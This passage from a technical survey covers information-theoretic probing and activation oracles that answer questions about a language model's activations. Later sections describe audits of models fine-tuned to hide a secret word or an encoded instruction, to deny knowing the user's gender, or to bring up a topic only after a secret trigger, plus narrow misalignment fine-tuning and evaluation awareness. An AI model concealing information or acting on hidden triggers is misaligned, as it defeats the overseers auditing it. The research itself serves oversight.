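$$G = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R)),$$

the information that the activation provides about the label beyond what the word alone provides. Because $c(R)$ is computed from $R$, the true gain cannot be negative.

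"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" estimated how much more information about part-of-speech tags a probe could extract from multilingual BERT's activations than from fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in eleven languages. In English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe reduced this to 0.23 bits with BERT's activations and to 0.39 bits with fastText, so the estimated gain from using BERT was 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages the estimated gain was zero or negative, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits.

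### What mutual information leaves out

Pimentel and colleagues attribute the impossible negative values to limited training data. The activations contain everything that identifies the word, but the probes could not learn to extract this information as well as they could use the word vectors. The difficulty of extraction therefore affected their experiment, although their definition leaves it out.

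Mutual information assumes an ideal observer that knows the true relation between activations and labels and can compute any function. An encrypted letter is as informative to this observer as the plain text. The observer also already knows that Lyon is in France, so no source network could help it name the country. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example. If we replace every sentence with its own arbitrary integer, the integers have the same mutual information with any label as BERT's activations, but are far less useful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

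The data-processing argument correctly rules out the claim that a network's activations contain information about the label that is missing from the text, but researchers usually ask a broader question. *Before the Choice* (2026) accepts the argument for deterministic models and takes the remaining question to be how the network organises and uses the information it received. Mutual information cannot help answer that question because, if a trained network and a random one both preserve their input, their activations have the same mutual information with the label, as do the first and last layers of either network.

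Pimentel and colleagues conceded that BERT may make grammar easier to extract, and called for a rigorous definition of ease. They also objected that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language includes remembering its words. This is a fair objection to choosing probes by selectivity alone, but not to running a control task.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of observers, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

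$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(y \mid r)\big].$$

The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement over the best member that receives no activation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. For linear predictions of a number, with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it is R² multiplied by the variance of the label. The R² that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for their map therefore measures usable information for linear observers.

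Unlike mutual information, usable information can rise through computation. Suppose an activation has two independent entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. The two entries determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the best a linear probe can do is give each answer a probability of one half, so the linear usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer computes a third entry that is 1 in exactly the "yes" cases, the linear usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Xu and colleagues make the same point with decryption, which makes a message more useful to any realistic reader.

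This makes the complaint about probes precise. Getting from the text to the label takes some computation, and the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ limits how much of it the observer can do. If $\mathcal{V}$ is unlimited, the observer can do all of it.

Hewitt and colleagues extended the measure to information beyond a baseline $B$, such as the fixed word vector:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R).$$

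In practice, they train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activation together, then take the difference between the losses. They used this method to settle a question that selectivity had reopened, whether ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second. When they compared each layer with the word vectors in the usual way, the first layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. When the probe also received the word vectors, the scores were 0.21 and 0.20, so most of the first layer's advantage was information that the word vectors already supplied.

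*How High Is 0.6?* puts the data-processing inequality to practical use. A probe cannot beat the best possible prediction from the full input, so that prediction is a ceiling, and a prediction from a few simple features of the input serves as a floor. The informative number is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

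In one experiment, small transformers had to combine the results of simulated studies, and a probe tested whether they had inferred how precise the evidence was. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. The score fell because the new data revealed less, not because the representation had deteriorated. For the world map, short letter sequences from the place names give a floor of 0.61. With the ceiling set at 1, the R² of 0.91 covers about 77% of the distance from floor to ceiling, so most of the result remains after this comparison, though the raw score overstates it.

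### Description length

$\mathcal{V}$-information depends on the best observer in the family, regardless of how many labels it takes to find that observer. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the difficulty of finding it in the score. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, she could send a label to which it gives probability $p$ in $-\log_2 p$ bits. Bob does not have the probe, however, so the message also needs bits to convey it.

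In the online code, they avoid sending the probe by training it as they go. Alice sends a first block of $n_1$ labels without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Alice has sent all $S$ blocks. The total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \big[-\log_2 q_{b-1}(y_j \mid r_j)\big],$$

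where $r_j$ is the activation that goes with label $y_j$, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$.

In an invented example, Alice sends 80 labels, each of which is one of four possible tags. Without a probe, each label takes 2 bits, for a total of 160 bits. She sends the labels in blocks of 10, 10, 20 and 40, once with real tags and once with a random tag for each word. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct tag in a block the same probability.

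| Labels | Real tags: probability of correct tag | Bits | Random tags: probability of correct tag | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 11–20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 21–40 | 0.71 | 10 | 0.35 | 30 |
| 41–80 | 0.84 | 10 | 0.50 | 40 |
| Total | | 50 | | 110 |

Suppose that after training on all 80 labels, both probes give each correct tag a probability of 0.84, so either could encode the whole set in 20 bits. Voita and Titov attribute the remaining bits of the online code to the model. There are 30 of these for the real tags and 90 for the random ones, because the probe needed only a few examples to learn the real tags but had to learn the random ones word by word.

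Voita and Titov's second method, the variational code, penalizes the probe's complexity directly by adding the bits needed to describe its weights to the loss. The two methods gave similar results. In the main experiment, they repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tests on ELMo with a two-hidden-layer probe. ELMo's layer 0 consists of the word vectors.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kbits) | Online code, random tags (kbits) |
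|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Accuracy was higher for random tags in eight of ten probe settings, while their code was longer in all ten. The code for random tags also grew longer from layer to layer, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity is easier to extract near the input.

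Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy in which they randomised everything above the word vectors. For parts of speech, a probe on the first layer above the word vectors had an accuracy of 97.8% on the trained network and 95.7% on the random one. The online code was 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one, about 50% more. For the word vectors alone, it was 462. Random layers therefore help a probe by mixing in context, but much less than trained layers do. The results were less clear for coreference, one of the seven tasks, in which the probe decides whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The variational code on the second layer was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), although the online code was shorter for the trained one.

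A short code still doesn't prove that the source network computed the answer. A probe that counts letters itself, for example, could learn to do so from few labels. Hewitt and colleagues add that researchers must choose a family of probes before they can compute a description length.

Pimentel later adopted a measure that also depends on the amount of data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, write that with unlimited data and computation there would be no point in using pretrained networks. They define information by what an observer can predict after $N$ labelled examples and plot it against $N$. With very few examples, their observer overfitted, so BERT's activations gave it less information than the tag frequencies alone. As $N$ grows, their measure approaches $\mathcal{V}$-information, or mutual information if the family includes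 the true relation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a related measure for whole datasets, the amount of structure that a computationally limited learner can acquire from the data. Their quick estimate is the area between the training-loss curve and the final loss, which is nearly the same as the part of the online code length attributed to the model.

### Two controls with the same form of error

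Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original complaint with the same mathematics that Pimentel and colleagues had used against it. They wrote the probe's loss as

$$H_q(Y \mid R) = H(Y) - I(Y;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The data fix $H(Y)$, so a low loss can result from high mutual information or from a small KL term. Zhu and Rudzicz take high mutual information to mean that the activation is informative, and a small KL term to mean that the probe has learned the task. If every layer preserves the input, the mutual information is the same everywhere, and any difference in loss between two layers must come from the KL term. Pimentel and colleagues treat that term as an estimation error, but it also reflects any difference in how easily a probe can extract the information.

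Zhu and Rudzicz then worked out how far each kind of control misses the information it is meant to measure. With losses in place of accuracies, the errors are

$$\Delta_{\text{task}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{random labels}} + \text{constant},$$

$$\Delta_{\text{function}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{altered activations}}.$$

Either control works well if the probe falls short of the ideal by about the same amount in the real and control experiments. Researchers cannot check this because they cannot compute any of the KL terms.

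Zhu and Rudzicz call the two controls equivalent when the randomisation is perfect, assuming that the random labels are independent of the activation. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not independent of it, because they depend on the word, which the activation identifies. The error formula still holds for these labels, with a different constant. But one control term then depends on how well the probe memorises arbitrary labels, and the other on how well it predicts real tags from the word alone.

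Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment also provides little support for equivalence. They ranked more than 10,000 probe configurations by both criteria in English, French and Spanish. The rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), though they report that the criteria "highly agree". They consider this agreement good because accuracy and loss versions of the same control agreed no better (0.06 to 0.18), but that comparison only shows that all of these rankings are unstable. The two controls have errors of the same form but can still favour different probes.

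### What the choice of observer commits a researcher to

Hewitt and colleagues describe a probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. With a linear probe, the hypothesis is that a weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough. A low score is evidence against that form of encoding but doesn't rule out others. *How High Is 0.6?* reviews a well-known case, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe labeled each square black, white or empty with 74% accuracy, below the 80% that a simple record of who placed each disc achieves. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reached 99%. Converting one set of labels into the other requires combining the owner of a disc with whose turn it is, the same kind of either-or rule that the linear probe failed on in the two-entry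 example.

One reason to use linear probes is that the network's own output layer is linear. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of models that process speech, argues from this that a linear probe measures information in a form the model could use. The argument is strongest at the last layer, since earlier activations also feed into non-linear modules. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, develop it into a theorem. If two networks always produce the same output scores, then under standard assumptions an invertible linear map, plus a possible shift, converts the final activations of one into those of the other. A suitable family of probes should therefore be able to make the same predictions from either network's activations. They prove that among families that form a finite-dimensional linear space, only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this condition, with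 linear probes being the degree-one case.

The theorem does not determine which degree to use, and the choice matters. On a task that required comparing tokens, degree-two probes scored 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points higher than linear ones. The theorem is also not evidence against multilayer probes. Their first layer can compensate for a change of coordinates, and they fall outside the result only because they do not form a linear space.

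Researchers who switch from prediction to intervention still have to choose how complex a function to allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied methods that match a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm and then change the activations to test the match. They proved that if the matching function can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In their experiments, even language models with random weights matched perfectly. They know of no principled way to trade the function's complexity against its accuracy. Pimentel, who had argued in 2020 for using the most powerful probe, is a co-author.

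When the observer is a large language model, the researcher assumes much less about how the information is encoded. The model can combine features, apply rules and recover parts of the input text, so it could score highly with almost any encoding. A low score is also harder to interpret, because $\mathcal{V}$-information is defined by the best member of the family, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that training a large language model does not guarantee reaching it. The error bound that Xu and colleagues prove for estimates from limited data is also looser for more complex families.

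The observer can also add its own knowledge to what it reads from the activation. The formula for usable information subtracts only what the observer can answer from the question alone. If the observer reads the word "Lyon" from the activation and supplies "France" itself, the full improvement still counts as usable information in the activation. Description length has the same problem when the observer is pretrained. Voita and Titov's probes started with random weights, so everything they learned added to the length of the code. A pretrained observer already knows where Lyon is, so its code would be short even if the source network had never connected Lyon to France.

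The conditional measure from Hewitt and colleagues suggests a better test for such observers, with the input text $X$ as the baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, R).$$

An observer without computational limits gains no information from an activation beyond what the text already provides, by the data-processing inequality. A real observer gains information only if the activation makes something available that the observer could not have worked out from the text.

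## Language models trained to answer questions about activations

A language model represents each token of its prompt as a vector. Researchers can therefore give one model, the observer, an activation from another, the source network, by replacing one token's vector with the activation and writing a question around it in ordinary words. The activation must have as many entries as the observer's own vectors, which is always true if the observer is a copy of the source network.

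### Patching without training

Two methods from early 2024 do this without training the observer. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) recorded an activation while a model processed one text, then replaced the activation at a placeholder in a second, unrelated prompt with it. To test whether the activation at "States" reveals the largest city of the United States, they ran the model on "The largest city in x" with that activation in place of the one at "x". They counted the answer as correct if "New York City" appeared in the next 20 tokens the model generated.

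The second prompt separates the activation from its original text, so any information about that text has to come from this one vector. The answers can also be more detailed than a probe's fixed labels. When the researchers asked for descriptions of the activation at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna, activations from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom". Layer 4 produced a description of a title held by queens, and only layer 6 produced a description of Diana herself.

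On 12 tasks of this kind, patching clearly beat linear probes on six and clearly lost on one. When the task was to name a company's chief executive, patching was right 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe. However, the test conditions favoured patching. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe. The researchers also tried inserting the activation at every layer and counted a success if any attempt produced the answer, while the probe made only one prediction.

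Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion point can add information of their own. The model may therefore supply "New York City" itself, as with Lyon and France.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used a prompt in which the activation takes the place of a message and the model has to summarise it. They noticed that the model tends to keep writing after it has described the activation. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may contain only "Mount Everest". They therefore gave each word $t_i$ of the description a relevancy score, the difference that the activation $h$ makes to its probability:

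$$P(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_{<i},\, h) - P(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_{<i}),$$

where $t_{<i}$ is the text written so far. Once "Mount Everest" is on the page, "tourist attraction" is likely with or without the activation, so its score is low. But a word that the model infers from the activation, such as "France" from "Lyon", also gets a high score.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of simulated worlds from text-based games. The model had to choose between two possible states of an object, and it did about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

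### LatentQA

During normal training, a language model's early layers never receive vectors from its middle layers. Barez and colleagues identify this mismatch as a weakness of patching and say that fine-tuning the observer on activations remedies it. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned an observer this way with a large set of questions and answers, much as other researchers train language models to answer questions about images.

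Answers to train on are hard to get because nobody knows in advance what an activation means. Pan and colleagues had a commercial language model write instructions for an assistant, such as "talk like a pirate", along with questions and answers about each instruction. They then ran the source network with the instruction in its prompt, recorded its activations, and trained the observer to give the answers. The labels therefore describe what the source network was instructed to do, even if it didn't follow the instruction.

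If the observer receives the activations at the instruction, it can recover the instruction's words and answer the question from them. Some training examples therefore contain only activations from the user's message that follows. In these examples, the observer can learn about the instruction only from information that attention carried forward. Other examples include the assistant's reply, where pirate slang, for instance, would reveal the instruction again.

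The 2026 conference version of *LatentQA* describes the observer as "a more expressive probe". The observer therefore has the same weakness as a multilayer probe.

### How an activation oracle receives its input

Pan and colleagues trained their observer mainly on questions about instructions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted an observer that could answer almost any question about an activation, including questions very unlike its training data. They built such oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle starts as a copy of its source network. For the first three, they kept the original weights fixed and trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a comparatively small set of additional weights. The Claude oracle differs in several details, including that they fine-tuned all of its weights.

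The oracle's prompt states the layer that the activations come from, then contains one placeholder per activation and a question. For three activations from a film review, it could be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The question marks are ordinary tokens that only reserve a position. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation $v_i$ to the vector $h_i$ that the oracle holds at the $i$-th placeholder:

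$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector. The fraction scales the activation to length 1, keeping only its direction, and the factor in front gives it the same length as $h_i$, the vector already there. If $h_i$ has length 10 and the activation has length 400, the oracle receives the activation shrunk to length 10. The oracle can therefore accept activations from different layers without separate adjustment, but it receives no information about their original lengths.

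LatentQA overwrote the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting after the second layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to addition. Injecting after the first layer worked 1 to 11% worse on the Llama model.

The training activations come from 25%, 50% and 75% of the source network's depth. On simple classification tasks, the oracles also worked at 33% and 66%, depths they weren't trained on, but did much worse in the first tenth of the network. Most tests used the halfway layer, which gave better results than the 75% layer on the tests with hidden secrets.

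### What the oracle practises

Karvonen and colleagues combined three training sets.

| Training set | Typical task | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | "What is the assistant's tone?" | 64,000 |
| Yes/no classification | "Is this statement true?" | 336,000 |
| Predicting neighbouring tokens | Write the tokens that came before or after the activations | 600,000 |

The first set of training examples comes from LatentQA, and the second consists of questions made from seven existing datasets. The third needs no labels, because the answers come from the text itself. Half of its text is from web pages and half is from conversations with chatbots. The whole mixture has one million examples, or about 65 million tokens. Training took about 10 hours for Qwen3-8B on a single H100, a data-centre chip, and 90 chip-hours for Llama-3.3-70B on the newer H200.

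None of the three sets requires the oracle to find something that the source network computed. Predicting the preceding tokens trains the oracle in text inversion, and an oracle that can recover the text can also judge a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in Italy" by itself. Karvonen and colleagues knew that many classification tasks become solvable in this way if the oracle receives activations from the whole text, so they supplied only one activation in two thirds of the classification examples. This makes recovering the text harder but doesn't rule it out, especially for short sentences.

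### Finding a secret word

The training data alone therefore cannot show what an oracle has learned to do. A better test uses a source network with a known secret that is not in its input. Cywiński and colleagues created 20 such networks in 2025 by fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B to play Taboo, a game in which one player describes a word without saying it. Each model has one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", and gives the user hints about it. The word never appears in the fine-tuning data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

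The test works as follows:

1. Researchers send the Taboo model the message "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The model gives a harmless reply that does not reveal it.
2. They record the activations at every token of the prompt.
3. They inject these into the oracle and ask, "What is the secret word in this text?"
4. They check whether the answer is correct.

The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. That method was a version of the logit lens, which applies a network's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer to see which words score highest.

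The oracle was trained only on activations from the original Gemma, so it could not have learned the secret words from its labels. The prompt doesn't contain the word either, and there are too many possible words for lucky guesses to explain the oracle's 21% score on Taboo. The information must have come from the fine-tuned network's activations. This score is therefore better evidence that the oracle reads the network than a much higher score on a question that the input text answers.

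Most answers were still wrong, and accuracy depended on which activations the oracle received. On Taboo, a single activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn worked noticeably better than activations from the full prompt. This change raised the accuracy of an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions from 4.4% to 21.6%. Researchers auditing a model with an unknown secret could not choose the position by comparing accuracy, because they would not know the correct answers.

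Asking the same question several times can help show which answers are more likely to be right. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each Taboo question and kept only the questions on which at least eight answers agreed. This left 19.4% of the questions, and 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter in their setup.

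### Three more audits

In the second audit, a version of Llama-3.3-70B received an extra instruction in base64, an encoding that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the model to follow the instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best interpretability baseline. But it did worse than simple prompting, in which researchers begin a user message with words such as "The secret is" and let the model complete it.

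Karvonen and colleagues state that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. This is doubtful for the encoded instruction, which is in the prompt. An oracle that recovered the encoded string might be able to decode it on its own. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the Taboo result that the oracle reads the source network.

The third audit used versions of Gemma trained to treat the user as a man or as a woman, and to deny having this information. The oracle named the right gender 97% of the time, more often than the best interpretability baseline, a method based on sparse autoencoders.

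For the misalignment audit, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, mixed half and half with ordinary chat. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then gave the oracle the difference between the two sets of activations. GPT-5, acting as auditor, received ten of the oracle's descriptions and had to identify what the model had been fine-tuned on.

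The audits averaged about 2 on a five-point scale, which means that the auditor had roughly identified the subject of the fine-tuning. The baseline, the Activation Difference Lens, did equally well. Higher scores required the auditor to notice that something was wrong with the model, which may not have been possible because only one of the six models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at a significant rate (18%). The audits therefore show that the oracle can identify the subject of narrow fine-tuning, but provide little evidence of whether it can detect misalignment.

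The ICML 2026 version of *Activation Oracles* reports that the oracle matched or exceeded the best baseline on three of the four audits, all except the one with the encoded instruction. The three include the misalignment audit, where the oracle only tied with the best baseline.

### More data or more varied data

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on one, two or all three of the training sets. Oracles trained on all three scored best in ten of twelve combinations of source network and test, and were within the margin of error of the best result in the other two. But each additional set made the training data larger as well as more varied, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

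Experiments on Qwen3-8B separated the two effects. One oracle trained on 400,000 system-prompt and classification examples. Another trained on the same number of examples, but in 60% of them it had to predict neighbouring tokens. The second did better on most tests, although it had fewer questions and answers to learn from. An oracle trained on the full million examples did best overall, so quantity also helped.

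The comparison at 400,000 examples doesn't establish that variety itself matters, because predicting neighbouring tokens may be a better training task than the ones it replaced. On the secret-keeping tests, oracles trained on the full mixture also beat those trained on a single task. This supports variety, but the single-task oracles also had fewer training examples.

The benefit also depended on the source network. On Gemma and Llama, training on system-prompt questions alone came within the margin of error of the best interpretability baselines on all three secret-keeping tests. On Qwen, the same training gave poor results on Taboo and on PersonaQA, a test with invented biographies, until the researchers added the other sets. Training on system-prompt questions alone was also less stable. On the gender test, it scored 91% with the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) and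 65% with the second best.

### Changes to the recipe

Bauer and colleagues think that the LatentQA questions teach the oracle to recover the text or guess, because the answers are often hard to get from the activations. They also object to training on predicting the next tokens of web pages, because an observer may need only the preceding text to do this.

They replaced the web pages with text written by the source network, and the LatentQA questions with new ones about the network's written reasoning. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the source network's activations on that text. This is a good way to discourage text inversion, but Sonnet was given only the text, so it had to guess what the activations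 would contain.

The researchers also read five neighbouring layers at once, around 62% of the network's depth, and doubled the injection strength. Together, all the changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where 0 is chance. The new questions produced the largest single gain, raising the score to 0.310, while the source network's own text had a small effect. They trained every version on 50 million tokens, so the improvement did not require more data.

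*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies an even newer recipe to Qwen3.6-27B. The recipe takes activations from every layer of the source network and puts each into the corresponding layer of the oracle, which avoids the mismatch between middle-layer activations and the oracle's early layers. The training data consist of 37.5% questions about the user, 37.5% prediction of web text, 20% prediction of the model's replies and 5% prediction of its next reasoning step. Training takes 4,500 steps of 64 examples each, for a total of 288,000 examples, less than a third of the original million.

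Training can also give an oracle biases unrelated to the activation. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to any yes/no question. On one task, which asked whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%. The activation still influenced the oracle's probabilities, though not enough to change its answer. The oracle usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and scoring it by that probability gave an AUROC of 0.83.

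*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) controlled for a similar bias, a preference for whichever option comes last. The study asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", asked again with the options reversed, and averaged the results.

### Differences, feature vectors and weight changes

The injection formula works for any vector with the right number of entries. In the misalignment audit, the oracle described differences between activations, although it had not been trained on such differences. The formula discards the vector's length, so a tiny difference is injected at the same size as a large one. An oracle can therefore suggest what fine-tuning changed, but not how much.

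Karvonen and colleagues also trained an oracle on feature vectors, the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder. They used 180,000 yes/no questions about some 45,000 features, based on explanations written with the help of GPT-5 mini. The oracle became much better at describing features, but it did not surpass the GPT-5 mini baseline, and its audit results hardly improved. The researchers left this training out of the final version.

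In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that, when attached to a fine-tuned model, lets the model answer questions about how fine-tuning changed it. The adapter doesn't take activations as inputs. They trained it on 4,660 fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a different topic that it brought up only when the user's message began with a secret code. The adapter learned to answer "What topic were you trained on?" without the code.

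On 100 new versions with new topics, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses at the topic from 20 ordinary conversations scored 1.38. The question gives no clue to the topic, and the topics were not among the training labels, so the adapter must have drawn on the changed weights. The adapter also worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger, scoring 4.66.

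Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to summarise news that a model had learned from fine-tuning, and it also performed well. But each adapter was essentially useless for the other's task. Broader training would take a lot of compute, because each training example is a separately fine-tuned model, whereas an activation oracle can learn from any text.

### The argument over general-purpose observers

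A general observer is appealing mainly because one tool can answer many questions, whereas a probe needs new labels and new training for each property. In a post on activation oracles, Anthropic hopes that the oracles can serve as probes "on demand", so that a researcher only has to write down the question. Some properties are also too complicated for a fixed set of labels, or too rare to collect enough examples.

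The audits partly support this. In the misalignment audit, the oracle used one fixed question, while the baseline needed about 100 trial runs per task to tune its settings. The researchers did a little tuning for the secret-keeping audits, however, writing two questions for each and choosing the better one on separate validation prompts. Anthropic also expects oracles to improve with more training data. The experiments so far support that, although Bauer and colleagues got a larger gain from better questions without adding data.

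An oracle answers only the questions it receives, so it can miss whatever nobody thinks to ask about. Each answer also takes more computation than producing the activation did.

Simpler methods also sometimes do as well as oracles. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a detailed description of the film *Her* and found three errors among its 14 factual claims. An oracle flagged three claims as doubtful, two of them correctly, but asking Qwen follow-up questions worked about equally well. This was a single example, but Bauer and colleagues, drawing on longer experience, found that reading a model's written reasoning often leads to the same insight as asking an oracle. Further training never made their oracles better than simple linear probes on a set of narrow tasks.

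They see more promise in open-ended questions, such as why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given activations from the last 50 tokens, the original oracle's explanations scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than the source network's explanations when it received the full text and the same question. With only the final activation, the oracle scored 1.26. The activations apparently provided information beyond the text, but the support is modest because the advantage was on one task and the score was low.

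The most serious objection is that the oracle is itself opaque. Karvonen and colleagues concede that it answers without showing its reasoning, and that it often guesses wrong because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence an oracle states in words gives almost no information about whether its answer is right.

An oracle's answer can be correct and still mislead readers about what the source network computed. Anthropic gives the example of a source network that represents several facts about a user but hasn't combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to identify users' backgrounds might draw that conclusion itself.

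## Answers drawn from the input text or from the observer's own knowledge

Li and colleagues tested whether an observer's answers come from the source network, its input text or the observer's own knowledge. Their experiments covered Patchscopes and an observer trained on the LatentQA questions, mostly with copies of one eight-billion-parameter model as both source network and observer.

### A baseline that receives only the text

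Li and colleagues began with six kinds of factual question that earlier studies had used to evaluate verbalisers. The source network processes a short text that mentions, say, a country, an athlete or a star, and the observer has to name the country's currency, the athlete's sport or the star's constellation. For the baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, with no activations. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

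| Model | Text only | LatentQA observer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

On average, neither observer beat the model that received only the text, so these questions test at most whether the activations still contain the input.

With Llama, the LatentQA observer did significantly better than the baseline at naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but significantly worse at naming the countries that dishes come from (0.45 against 0.58). Its occasional advantage may only reflect the 20-token limit, because LatentQA training teaches short answers and an ordinary chat model often takes longer to reach the answer. The Patchscopes scores are unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same tests one after another instead of in parallel, the Patchscopes average with Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

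### Turning activations back into text

An observer can answer from the input text only if the activations preserve it. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues trained separate inversion models to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset. Given the activations from every token position, the models reconstructed the text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. With a single activation, the best score was 13, but the reconstructions often kept the general sense. For "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", one model wrote "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

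They then gave an ordinary Llama model the reconstructed text and the original question. With text reconstructed from all the activations, it averaged 0.64 on the six kinds of question, while the LatentQA observer scored 0.61 on activations from the same layer. With text reconstructed from a single activation, it averaged 0.31, compared with about 0.10 when that activation was patched into one layer of the observer. Patchscopes did better than inversion only when every layer was tried and a success at any of them counted.

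Text inversion is therefore possible and sufficient to explain the scores. The experiment does not prove that verbalisers work this way, since they could reach the same accuracy by another route. It also does not completely rule out that the reconstructed text contains something the source network added, though Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained the inversion models to reproduce the input exactly.

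### People who do not exist

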